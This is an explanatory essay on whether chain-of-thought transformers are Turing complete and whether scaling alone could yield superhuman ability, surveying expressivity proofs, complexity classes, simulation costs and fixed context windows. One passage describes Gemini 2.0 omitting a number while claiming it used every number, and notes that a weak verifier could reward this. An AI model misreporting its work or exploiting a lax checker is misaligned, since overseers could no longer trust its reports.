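# Are Transformers Turing Complete, and Would That Make Scaling Enough for Superhuman Ability?

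## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. A system is *Turing complete* if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Computer scientists have shown that, under certain assumptions, a transformer that writes text and then reads it back in is Turing complete. Some people who write about AI argue that if a language model can already run any algorithm, developers don't have to invent a new kind of machine to get superhuman ability and only have to train the existing kind at greater scale.

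The reasoning has four premises:

1. A transformer that reads its own output can run any algorithm.
2. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have room for a very large number of operations.
3. Training, and reinforcement learning above all, searches through the algorithms that the transformer could run.
4. More scale makes that search succeed more often.

The argument's conclusion is that scaling is enough for superhuman ability. Scaling means using more parameters (also called weights), more data, or more computation, either in training or when the model answers, without changing the basic method.

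### Turing machines

Turing described his machine in 1936, before electronic computers existed, to make precise what it means to follow a procedure. The machine has a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one combination of current state and symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only a few rules. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it finds a 0 or a blank square, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, giving 1100 (twelve).

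This machine can only add one. Turing also showed that a single *universal machine* can do the work of all the others. Its rule table never changes. Its tape holds the rules of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out the steps the other machine would take. With the add-one rules and 1011 on its tape, it too ends with 1100. A laptop is a universal machine with a limited tape, since the same chip can run different programs.

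The *Church-Turing thesis*, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached separately in the 1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute. Long multiplication is such a procedure, so some Turing machine can do it. The thesis can't be proved because "procedure" is an informal notion, but nobody has found an accepted counterexample in ninety years.

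The argument about scaling also assumes, though the four premises do not state it, that a brilliant mathematician's thinking amounts to a procedure, however long and messy. If it does, some Turing machine can carry it out, and so can anything Turing complete. A reader who rejects this assumption can accept all the mathematics without accepting the conclusion about scaling. Turing completeness also has a limit, because Turing proved that no machine, including a Turing-complete transformer, can decide for every program and every input whether the program will eventually stop. "Any problem" can therefore only mean any problem that some algorithm solves.

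### How a language model computes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; a model might split "unhappily" into "un", "happi" and "ly". A *forward pass* is one run of the network, which takes the input tokens and predicts the next one. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Paris". In *autoregressive decoding*, a simple program outside the network picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The input is now "The capital of France is Paris", and the next token might be a full stop. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

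The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can take only a fixed number of sequential steps. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) compares the difficulty to adding 20-digit numbers. Anyone who can add small numbers can find the sum with pencil and paper by working leftward from the ones place, but people don't do it by looking at the numbers and writing down the whole answer at once.

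A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer and can read back, so it serves as the model's paper. In *LLM Reasoning* (2025), the slides for a Stanford lecture, Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind gives the example of joining the last letters of the words in "artificial intelligence". A model can answer "le" at once, or it can first write that "artificial" ends in "l" and "intelligence" ends in "e", and then join the two letters.

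These written tokens serve as the Turing machine's tape. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves that they let a transformer compute more, and that how much more depends on how many tokens it writes.

Chains of thought began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write them without prompting. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a researcher's concerns that this text may not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. The first concern doesn't affect the argument from Turing completeness, which needs the tokens only as working memory, not as an honest explanation. The second is more of a problem for the argument, because tokens that can be deleted without harm were not serving as working memory. The length of a chain of thought is therefore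 a poor measure of how much computation the model has done with it.

### Having an algorithm and finding it

The proofs about transformers and Turing machines concern *expressivity*, which is the range of functions a kind of model can compute with some setting of its weights. *Learnability* concerns which functions a training method finds with a feasible amount of data and computation. Proving that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them, just as knowing that some combination opens a lock does not help anyone find it.

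*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects constructions that show what transformers can express. Researchers set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it carries out an algorithm, instead of training it on data. Such a construction proves that suitable parameters exist but gives no reason to think that training would find them.

Addition shows how training can miss an algorithm and why more scale might help. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, estimates that a network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to encode the general method. When the training data contain few sums, a memorised table predicts them well enough, so the network learns the table instead of the method. Once the data contain far more sums than a table of reasonable size can hold, the simplest model that still predicts them "just is arithmetic".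 This is a plausible mechanism for premise 4, but the explanation was offered after the fact and does not show how much data a harder algorithm would need.

*Reinforcement learning* with automatically checked answers is another way to search. In the loop Zhou's slides describe, the model generates step-by-step solutions to a set of problems, and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the loop repeats. Each solution is a written record of some method, so the loop in effect tries out methods and keeps those that work, without anyone having to show the model how a person would solve the problems. The argument relies most on reinforcement learning because a model that only imitates human solutions has no obvious way to surpass the people who wrote them. Zhou also makes a more practical objection to training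 on human solutions: the results do not generalise well, and scaling does not help much.

One of Zhou's examples shows, apparently by accident, how much training depends on the verifier. The task is to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each number once, with only addition and multiplication. Google's Gemini 2.0 answered (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1) and said it had used every number once. Both brackets come to 45, and 45 × 45 is 2025, but the 6 is missing. (Replacing 9 × 3 with 6 × 3 + 9 fixes the answer.) A verifier that only calculated the product would reward this answer and so nudge the model towards dropping numbers. In the slides, Zhou ranks a reliable verifier above the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

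### Who has made the argument

Zhou's slides also state the mathematical part carefully. If a Boolean circuit of size T can solve a problem, then a transformer of constant size can solve it by generating O(T) intermediate tokens. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size T is the number of gates, and O(T) means that the number of tokens grows at most in proportion to T. A transformer that must answer directly either needs very many layers or cannot solve the problem at all. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-wrote, is the source of the result. Its abstract presents the work as a study of expressiveness, and the slides' wording of the theorem does not mention training.

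A looser wording has circulated online, in which transformers "can solve any problem" if they may generate as many intermediate tokens as they need. On Hacker News, the user candiddevmike quoted this sentence and objected that one could say the same of humans, given enough generations to think. Another user, wizzwizz4, made a better objection, granting that transformers can represent any algorithm if they are large enough and run for long enough, but arguing that this gives them no special ability to find one, and that "finding the correct algorithms is the hard part of the problem". A third user, shawntan, who had written one of the earlier papers on the subject, warned that results in this field depend on their assumptions, since arbitrary numerical precision can yield Turing completeness while finite precision gives a more restrictive result.

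The user visarga raised a different objection, that people make discoveries by testing ideas against the world, and a language model alone is like a person in a locked cell who can't run the tests. Someone arguing from Turing completeness can reply that an algorithm may include instructions to run experiments and read the results. That is true, but the model would then need laboratories and time as well as computation, and training a larger network doesn't provide more of either.

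The whole argument, including the step about learning, appears on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. In *speck1447's shortform*, a thread of brief posts, the user speck1447 had offered two explanations for the odd mix of strengths and weaknesses in leading language models. Perhaps sheer computation works on far more problems than one would expect, as it did on chess for IBM's Deep Blue. Or perhaps cognition has several parts that need not be related, in which case language models would probably not reach superintelligence without a change of architecture.

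In reply to the idea of missing parts, one respondent pointed out that evolution has no mind and still found every part that humans have, so a general learning method might find more of them at larger scale. The respondent then argued that "an LLM with a chain of thought is a general-purpose computer," which could in principle implement any cognitive algorithm if training finds the right weights. On this view, anyone who claims that a language model can't do something is claiming that the learning methods won't train it to. The respondent added that learning methods work better with more scale, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers might even teach models to experiment with ways of training themselves.

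The reply covers every premise except the one about room in the weights, which it takes for granted. speck1447 agreed that learning was the relevant consideration and suspected that it has a ceiling. On this view, a loosely held intuition, training within a given architecture may stop favouring the formation of circuits beyond a certain size, however many layers are added. After trying Anthropic's model Fable 5, speck1447 wrote more firmly, expecting further improvement but no general superintelligence from existing methods.

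A more guarded version of the argument, also from LessWrong, holds that plain scaling can produce general intelligence only if training keeps working as it grows, the model can represent the necessary computations, and new capabilities appear at scales people can actually reach. On this view, long reasoning traces probably meet the representation requirement, but that doesn't imply that scaling will succeed.

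### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The guarded version supports only the weak conclusion that nothing in principle prevents transformers from reaching superhuman ability. For any task that some algorithm performs, some setting of the weights and some number of tokens would let a transformer perform it. The strong conclusion is that scaling will produce superhuman ability with amounts of computation, data and money that people can plausibly assemble. *The Scaling Hypothesis* leans towards the strong conclusion. It describes intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale that was out of reach in 2020. Its main evidence is GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples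 in its input.

The weak conclusion does not imply the strong one, even with premise 4, because "more often" can still mean almost never. Suppose training has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding some algorithm, and every tenfold increase in computation doubles that chance. Premise 4 is then true, but a millionfold increase in computation raises the chance to only 64 in a trillion. The strong conclusion depends on the rate of improvement, which only experiments can determine.

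The argument also needs the algorithm to run in a reasonable time. Zhou's theorem lets the number of tokens grow with the size of the circuit. A model that generates one token per gate, at a hundred tokens a second, would take more than three hundred years to evaluate a circuit of a trillion gates. The LessWrong reply therefore goes too far in treating every claim about what a language model can't do as a claim about training. Some of those claims are about running time, which better training reduces only if the model learns a shorter method.

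Some people accept the weak conclusion but reject the strong one. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* accepts that a system which generates one thought after another can in principle build up all sequential reasoning, but still considers short timelines unlikely. *Can Transformers Solve Everything?*, a personal blog post, starts from the Church-Turing thesis and asks why we haven't computed everything yet. It attributes this to too little computing power, too little good data, and the wrong algorithms.

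"Superhuman" ability can be narrow, meaning better than any person at one kind of task, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, or general, meaning better than any person at practically every intellectual task. Machine learning achieved the narrow kind long ago. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman at Go, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists it among the successes of bigger models and richer training signals.

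Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the Alignment Forum, denies that such cases show much about general ability. He argues that developers can improve a model quite a lot on verifiable tasks without making it more capable in general, and that AlphaZero's success does not imply that scaling its methods leads to general superintelligence. He thinks the kind of training that produced o1 is more promising, because the tactics o1 uses in long reasoning traces reportedly also work in non-technical domains. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that even automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence across all domains. If Reed is right, the LessWrong suggestion that models might learn to train themselves is not enough to support the general claim.

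Go suits reinforcement learning because the rules determine who has won. Zhou's slides acknowledge a weakness of the method, that not all tasks can be verified automatically. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, or test a program against a good set of tests. No comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a research agenda, and general superhuman ability would have to include skill at both.

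## How writing intermediate steps lets a transformer simulate any Turing machine

The argument's first premise is about transformers that read their own output. A transformer that must answer in a single forward pass is a much weaker computer, and the proofs of Turing completeness start from that limitation.

### What a single forward pass can compute

Computer scientists measure the power of a forward pass by asking what kind of Boolean circuit could do the same work. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results, most of which place standard transformers in a class called *TC0*. A problem belongs to TC0 if a family of circuits solves it, one circuit for each input length, under these conditions:

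- The depth, meaning the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same however long the input gets.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial of the input length.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs.

A forward pass fits this description because the network has a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A shallow block of gates can compute one layer, so a fixed number of blocks can compute the whole network. The majority gates are needed for *attention*, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. Attention averages over as many numbers as there are tokens, and AND, OR and NOT gates can't do that in constant depth. The result assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision for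 an input of n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the network is in a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates.

TC0 circuits can still multiply two long numbers or sort a list, because both tasks split into parts that gates can do side by side. The harder problems are those in which each step seems to need the result of the step before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input is a long list of swaps. Anyone can find the final order by making the swaps one at a time, but nobody knows a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size that finds it. Tracking the cups is an example of simulating a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states and no tape. Theorists also expect TC0 to exclude evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a directed graph has a route from one point to another, and working out whether a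 set of if-then rules is consistent.

All of these expectations rest on the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1. NC1 circuits can have depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, but their gates take at most two inputs. Simulating automata is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could simulate every automaton, the two classes would be equal. The other problems on the list are at least as hard, so the conjecture implies that they are outside TC0 too. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody seems close to proving it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even proved that some problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC0.

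*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on transformers, assuming the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every arithmetic expression, or solve every system of linear equations, in one pass. The theorem doesn't give that length for any particular model, so we can't use it to predict whether a given network will fail at fifty symbols or at fifty million.

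A transformer can also do more in one pass if its depth grows with the input, even slowly. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a result that one pass is enough to simulate automata and find routes in graphs if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input then adds only a few layers. Theorists don't expect such a shallow solution for the if-then rules problem, which is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

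### Recording a Turing machine in tokens

Writing intermediate steps lifts the limit on depth, because every new token goes through all the layers again. Feng and colleagues describe the network's "effective depth" as proportional to the length of its chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, uses this depth to run a Turing machine, with one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which the head moves, rather than a copy of the tape. These records are enough to work out what is on the tape at any moment, much as a complete list of edits is enough to reconstruct a document.

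To produce the next token, the network has to work out where the head is, find out which symbol is in that cell, and apply the machine's rule. A variant of the add-one machine shows how. The earlier version started at the right-hand digit. This one starts at the left, so it has to return to cells it has already visited. In its first state, *scan*, it leaves each digit as it is and moves right. When it reaches a blank it moves left and enters the state *carry*. From there it adds one by the same rules as before. On the input 011, which is three, the transformer emits seven tokens:

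| Token | Head at cell | Symbol read | Where the network finds it | Token emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | scan, 0, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | scan, 1, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | input | scan, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | no record of this cell | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | token 2 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | token 1 | halt, 1, stay |

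Three more tokens then give the answer. The network reads the cells from left to right and writes 1, 0, 0, which is four. (Merrill and Sabharwal's version also has an opening token for the starting state, and separate tapes for input and output.)

Token 6 shows how attention finds the head. By then the head has moved right three times and left twice, so it is in cell 2, one cell to the right of where it began. Attention can't add up the moves directly, because it averages. With right counted as +1 and left as −1, the average of the five moves is 1/5. The head was also in cell 2 when the network produced token 2, but it had moved only once, so the average was 1. Because the same cell gives two different averages, a search for earlier visits would miss the match.

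Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the *layer-norm hash*. It uses layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that shifts a list of numbers so that its mean is zero and then, in their version, scales it to length 1. The hash of two numbers x and y is

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

Multiplying x and y by the same factor leaves the hash unchanged. The network sets x to the average move and y to 1 divided by the number of moves. This gives φ(1/5, 1/5) at token 6 and φ(1, 1) at token 2, which both equal (½, ½, −½, −½). Attention scores a match by multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results. The score is exactly 1 when the cells are the same and less than 1 when they differ, such as about 0.95 for cells 2 and 3.

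That margin shrinks quickly along the tape. For cells 100 and 101 places from the start, the score is only about five billionths below 1. The construction therefore needs more digits of precision as the computation gets longer.

To produce the answer tokens, the network must find the final symbol in each cell. Token 2 wrote a 1 in cell 2, and token 6 later replaced it with a 0. Both records match when the network reads cell 2, so Merrill and Sabharwal add a term to the attention score that favours the later record. If the head has never visited a cell, the network takes the symbol from the input, or treats the cell as blank if it lies beyond the input.

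Finally, the *feed-forward network*, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, uses the state and the symbol to look up the machine's next action in a table. For the add-one machine, this table has six entries, one for each combination of two states and three symbols.

For *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) wrote a compiler for a construction of this type. It turns a Turing machine's rules into the weights of a working transformer, and they checked the results on randomly generated machines.

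### One transformer for every machine

In the example, the rules are in the weights and the tape is in the tokens, so a different machine needs different weights. The usual definition of Turing completeness allows that. *Position* (2026), a paper about the role of context management in these proofs, defines a collection of objects as Turing complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some member computes it. Each member must also accept inputs of any length, which a model with a fixed context window does not.

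A single set of weights is enough to simulate any Turing machine if the transformer simulates a universal machine and the prompt contains the rules of the machine to imitate. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), by Qiu, Xu, Bao and Tong, gives such a construction. The overhead is modest, since a universal machine can carry out t steps of another machine in about t log t steps. This brings the theory closer to how people use language models, where only the prompt changes.

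Li and Wang suggest that the prompt might not need to contain an algorithm. Their transformer could simulate Levin's universal search, a procedure that tries all possible programs and solves any problem with checkable answers as fast as the best program for it, apart from a constant factor. They take this as a sign that one fixed transformer can in principle achieve "a form of general reasoning ability". It is a weak sign because the constant factor can be enormous. The factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the best program, so for a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, it has more than 300 digits. A few pages of ordinary code could also have run universal search decades ago, so the ability to run it isn't enough for general intelligence.

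### What the proofs assume

The best-known early proof is *Attention Is Turing Complete* (2021), by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic. It also uses one token for each machine step. Unlike today's language models, its transformer has a separate encoder for reading the input, leaves out layer normalisation, and labels each position i with the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal object to these labels because a transformer with layer normalisation can't represent a number that grows without limit.

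*Big Bird* (2020) adapts the same strategy to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few others. The network then needs several tokens to gather the information for each simulated step, and that number grows roughly with the square root of the position in the chain. Simulating any Turing machine therefore doesn't require every token to attend to every other token, though the restriction makes this version slower.

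Merrill and Sabharwal's own transformer has only a decoder, like current language models, and works with or without labels for positions. Their assumptions are these:

- Attention is "saturated", so it averages over the best-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every token.
- A token can't attend to itself.
- Each part of a layer can apply normalisation to a selected part of its input instead of all of it.
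- Precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

None of these is outlandish, but no standard model satisfies all of them.

The theorem in Zhou's slides, which Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved in 2024, starts from circuits instead of Turing machines. The transformer computes the gates one at a time, looking up each gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written. Its precision stays constant, and its width grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes a circuit of about t log t gates, so this construction needs slightly more tokens than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

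The slides describe this transformer as having constant size, but Brösamle and Eckstein point out that it relies on positional encodings, the vectors that tell a network where each token stands, which someone has to design for the particular problem. These encodings store the circuit's wiring. By their count, the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of machine steps, so a machine that ran for a trillion steps would need a transformer with more than a trillion parameters. A circuit also handles only one input length, so longer inputs need new encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is more useful for the argument about scaling, because its transformer stores the machine's rules, which don't increase in number with the length of the run.

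Feng and colleagues prove a less general result, but one closer to ordinary mathematics. Their transformer evaluates an arithmetic expression by repeatedly rewriting it with one more operation carried out. Working modulo 11, it would turn (2 + 3) × 4 into 5 × 4 and then into 9. Five layers with five attention heads each (an attention head is one separate search through the earlier tokens) are enough for expressions of any length. For linear equations, four layers can carry out the elimination method taught in schools. A single pass can't solve either problem if TC0 and NC1 differ. Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime, every number fits in one token and the proof avoids long decimals.

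They also prove that a chain of thought can handle a broad class of *dynamic programming* problems, which an algorithm solves by working through smaller versions first and reusing the answers. They then trained small transformers on four tasks of these kinds. Models that had to answer directly were mostly below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions solved the tasks, including some instances longer than those in training. This is better evidence than most expressivity papers offer, but the researchers supplied the method in the worked solutions, so the models didn't have to discover it.

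### How much a given number of tokens adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's main result relates the number of tokens to the classes of problems that a transformer can solve. Let t be the number of intermediate tokens for an input of length n, and let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer solves with that many. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

where TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE the problems that it can solve with the given amount of tape. The first part is the simulation above. The second holds because a machine that imitates the transformer only has to store the tokens and a little scratch work for each pass. A further bound limits the transformer to what a Turing machine can do in roughly t² + n² steps, since each new token looks back at all the earlier ones.

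With a *logarithmic* number of intermediate tokens (around ten for an input of 1,000 symbols), a transformer can compute little more than it can with none. Under standard conjectures, it still can't find routes in directed graphs, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few tokens would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a stricter result, that such a transformer stays inside TC0. This is because ten tokens from a two-symbol alphabet can form only 1,024 chains, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it.

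The first clear gain comes with a *linear* number of steps, around 1,000 tokens for the same input, which lets the transformer simulate any finite automaton. In the cup problem, it would write down the new order after each swap. It still can't parse every context-free language (the kind of nested structure found in programming languages) unless there is a parsing method that takes only about n² steps, and no such method is known.

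With a *quadratic* number of intermediate tokens, around a million, a transformer can find a route in a directed graph by ordinary depth-first search. If the number of tokens can be any *polynomial* in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that running a large transformer that many times is "likely intractable in practice".

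Only a chain of unlimited length gives full Turing completeness. The transformer must then end the chain itself by emitting a special token, because the length of an arbitrary computation cannot be calculated in advance.

### What the simulation costs

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only one token per machine step, but its precision grows with the length of the run, and generating each token requires attending to the whole chain so far. Li and Wang avoided the growth in precision by building a transformer whose total number of bits stays the same however long the input is.

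A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its context window as a queue. At each step, the network reads the oldest token, at the front, and adds a new one at the back. The queue holds the contents of the machine's tape in a loop. Because the network can only take symbols from the front, reaching the cell to the left of the head can require cycling through the whole tape. Simulating one step of a machine with s cells of tape can therefore take about s tokens. At that rate, a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells would take about a billion tokens.

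A follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), sharply reduces this overhead. It splits the tape across many queues of increasing size. The small queues hold the cells near the head, and the network seldom uses the large ones. The number of tokens per step falls from s to about s raised to the power 6k/K, where k is the number of tapes and K is the total number of attention heads across all layers. Li and Wang put K between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern language models. With two tapes and K at 6,000, the exponent is 0.002, and s to that power is at most 2 for any tape of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The estimate leaves out constant factors. In the slides for their conference talk, Li and Wang (2026) say it is an open problem whether the overhead can be constant for every tape length. They also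 say that their construction requires knowing in advance how much tape the machine will use.

The table compares the main constructions for a machine that runs for t steps and uses s tape cells on an input of length n. It omits constant factors.

| Construction | What grows with the run | Tokens in view | Tokens per machine step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic | precision (log t) | n + t | 1 |
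| Merrill and Sabharwal | precision (log t) | n + t | 1 |
| Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma | width (log t) and positional encodings | t log t | log t |
| Qiu and colleagues | precision (log t) | t log t | log t |
| Li and Wang, one queue | nothing | s | s |
| Li and Wang, many queues | nothing | s | a small power of s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | depth and width (log t), precision (log log t) | t | 1 |

No construction in the table keeps everything small. The last construction seems closest to how developers build models, because they add layers and width, and because a logarithm grows so slowly that even a very long run would need only a moderately larger network.

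Another way to use fewer tokens is to do more work before writing each one. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that pass their internal state through the same layers L times for every token. This divides the number of tokens per machine step by L, up to a limit that depends on the length of the tape. It doesn't reduce the total computation, because each token takes L times as much work.

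All these figures count the steps of a Turing machine, which is slow because it has to move its head through memory one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that an algorithm with t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and therefore about t² tokens. They reduce the number of tokens by having the transformer simulate an ordinary computer directly. Whenever the program changes its memory, the transformer writes down the address and the new value. To read from memory, it attends to the latest record with the right address. This takes about t multiplied by the square of the word length, which is the number of bits in each stored number, or only t multiplied by the word length if the program doesn't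 multiply or divide.

For example, sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps on an ordinary computer, and a laptop finishes in less than a second. Doing it by way of a Turing machine could take a transformer 20 trillion tokens, or more than 6,000 years at a hundred tokens a second. The direct method, with 25-bit words, takes around 500 million tokens, or about two months at the same speed. These figures are rough and ignore constant factors.

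Better constructions can't reduce the number of tokens indefinitely. Li, Svete and colleagues note that a chain has to spell out every word it stores, and longer words take more tokens when the alphabet is fixed. Their method already matches this minimum, up to constant factors, for programs without multiplication or division. Li and Wang cite a result that a transformer of fixed depth needs a chain at least proportional to the input length to find routes in graphs or to recognise regular languages, which are the languages finite automata can recognise. In 2025, Bavandpour and colleagues worked out similar minimums for several standard algorithmic problems, but only for hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

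Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound implies that a problem needing T Turing machine steps needs at least about √T tokens, because t tokens can do at most about t² steps of work. This holds once the problem is large enough for the size of the network to stop mattering. A chain of thought can therefore have fewer tokens than the computation has steps, but it can't reduce a long computation to a few sentences.

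### Probabilities instead of yes or no

In the proofs so far, the transformer gives one definite answer. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) object that comparing the Turing machines in these proofs with language models is a category error. These Turing machines accept or reject strings, whereas a language model defines a probability distribution over strings. Two language models could allow exactly the same strings but give them different probabilities. The outputs don't match either, because the simulating transformer writes symbols for states and head movements that the Turing machine never outputs.

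Nowak and colleagues answer their own objection by changing both sides of the comparison. They replace the ordinary Turing machine with a *probabilistic* one, which chooses at random among several possible moves at each step and so defines a distribution over its outputs. They also remove the chain of thought from the model's text with a simple finite-state device that copies only the symbols belonging to the answer. The probability of an answer is then the total probability of all the texts that reduce to it. If only two chains lead to "yes", with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, then "yes" has probability 0.5.

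Under these definitions, for every probabilistic Turing machine there is a transformer with a chain of thought that assigns the same probability to every string, and every such transformer has a matching machine.

Here the chain also records random choices, which the earlier proofs didn't need. A probabilistic machine can reach the same visible output by different routes, and its next move may depend on the route. A model that writes only the output keeps no record of this. If it also writes down each state it picks at random, it can read the state back and continue from there.

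The result helps the argument about scaling because it shows that picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, as deployed models usually do, is no obstacle in principle. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, every token follows with certainty. However, the result relies on unbounded precision, which Nowak and colleagues call unrealistic. Randomness doesn't add any computable functions, since an ordinary Turing machine can work through all the random choices one by one.

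## Whether a real model with a fixed context window is Turing complete

Every proof in the previous section lets the number of tokens in view, the precision, or the size of the network grow with the computation. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision, and a fixed *context window*, the largest number of tokens the network can read in one forward pass. The objection is that such a model, on its own, has only finitely many states and so can't be Turing complete.

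Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the window holds a million of them. The window can then have about 10 to the power of 5 million different contents. Suppose also that the program outside the network always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest token when the window is full. The contents of the window then determine its contents at the next step. Because the number of possible contents is finite, the model must eventually either stop or return to contents it has had before, in which case it repeats the same cycle forever. The model alone is therefore a finite automaton, whereas a Turing machine can avoid such a cycle because it can always move on to unused tape.

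### The reply that every computer is finite

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory also has a finite number of states, about 10 to the power of 41 billion, which is far more than the model has. People still consider laptops general-purpose computers. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, use the ordinary standard, which is that people can program such a computer to do any computable task "within its available resources".

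The reply is right that a finite number of states is no practical handicap when the number is this large. But a laptop is also a good approximation to a Turing machine because its memory can be expanded. If a program runs out of space, the owner can add memory, and the same processor will follow the same instructions on a larger problem. A Turing machine likewise has a fixed table of rules and a tape of any length.

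A language model would be comparable to a Turing machine if the same network, with the same weights, precision and window, could handle larger and larger problems when given more storage outside the window. Whether it can depends on the program that moves text between the storage and the window.

### One fixed system or a family of models

In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He describe a deployed model as a system of three fixed parts: a transformer, a decoding rule that picks the next token, and a *context manager* that selects the tokens in the window at each step. Turing completeness then requires a single system to handle inputs of every length.

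They contrast this with a *scaling family*, in which a longer input or a longer run requires another model with a larger window or more precision. Most published proofs are about scaling families. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, for example, attends to the input and the whole chain of thought at once, so its window has to grow with every step. Li and Wang's transformer has constant precision, but its window must be as long as the simulated machine's tape. Of the constructions that Cui, Wei and He survey, only two keep the transformer fixed, and Dale Schuurmans worked on both.

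Cui, Wei and He compare a scaling family to a family of Boolean circuits, which needs a separate circuit for each input length. In their view, proofs about scaling families show how many resources a problem needs and don't establish Turing completeness.

The comparison suits the construction by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, in which the positional encodings store a different circuit for each input length. It fits Merrill and Sabharwal's construction less well, because the weights there are the same for every length and only the window and the precision grow, which is more like adding memory to a laptop. Even so, developers can't increase the window and precision of a finished network as easily as an owner can add memory.

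*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an unlimited window would not make a transformer Turing complete without extra precision. Transformers commonly mark positions using sines and cosines, and with a fixed number of digits these marks eventually repeat. Attention weights also become so small that the network rounds them to zero. As a result, no transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, or even get every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 right.

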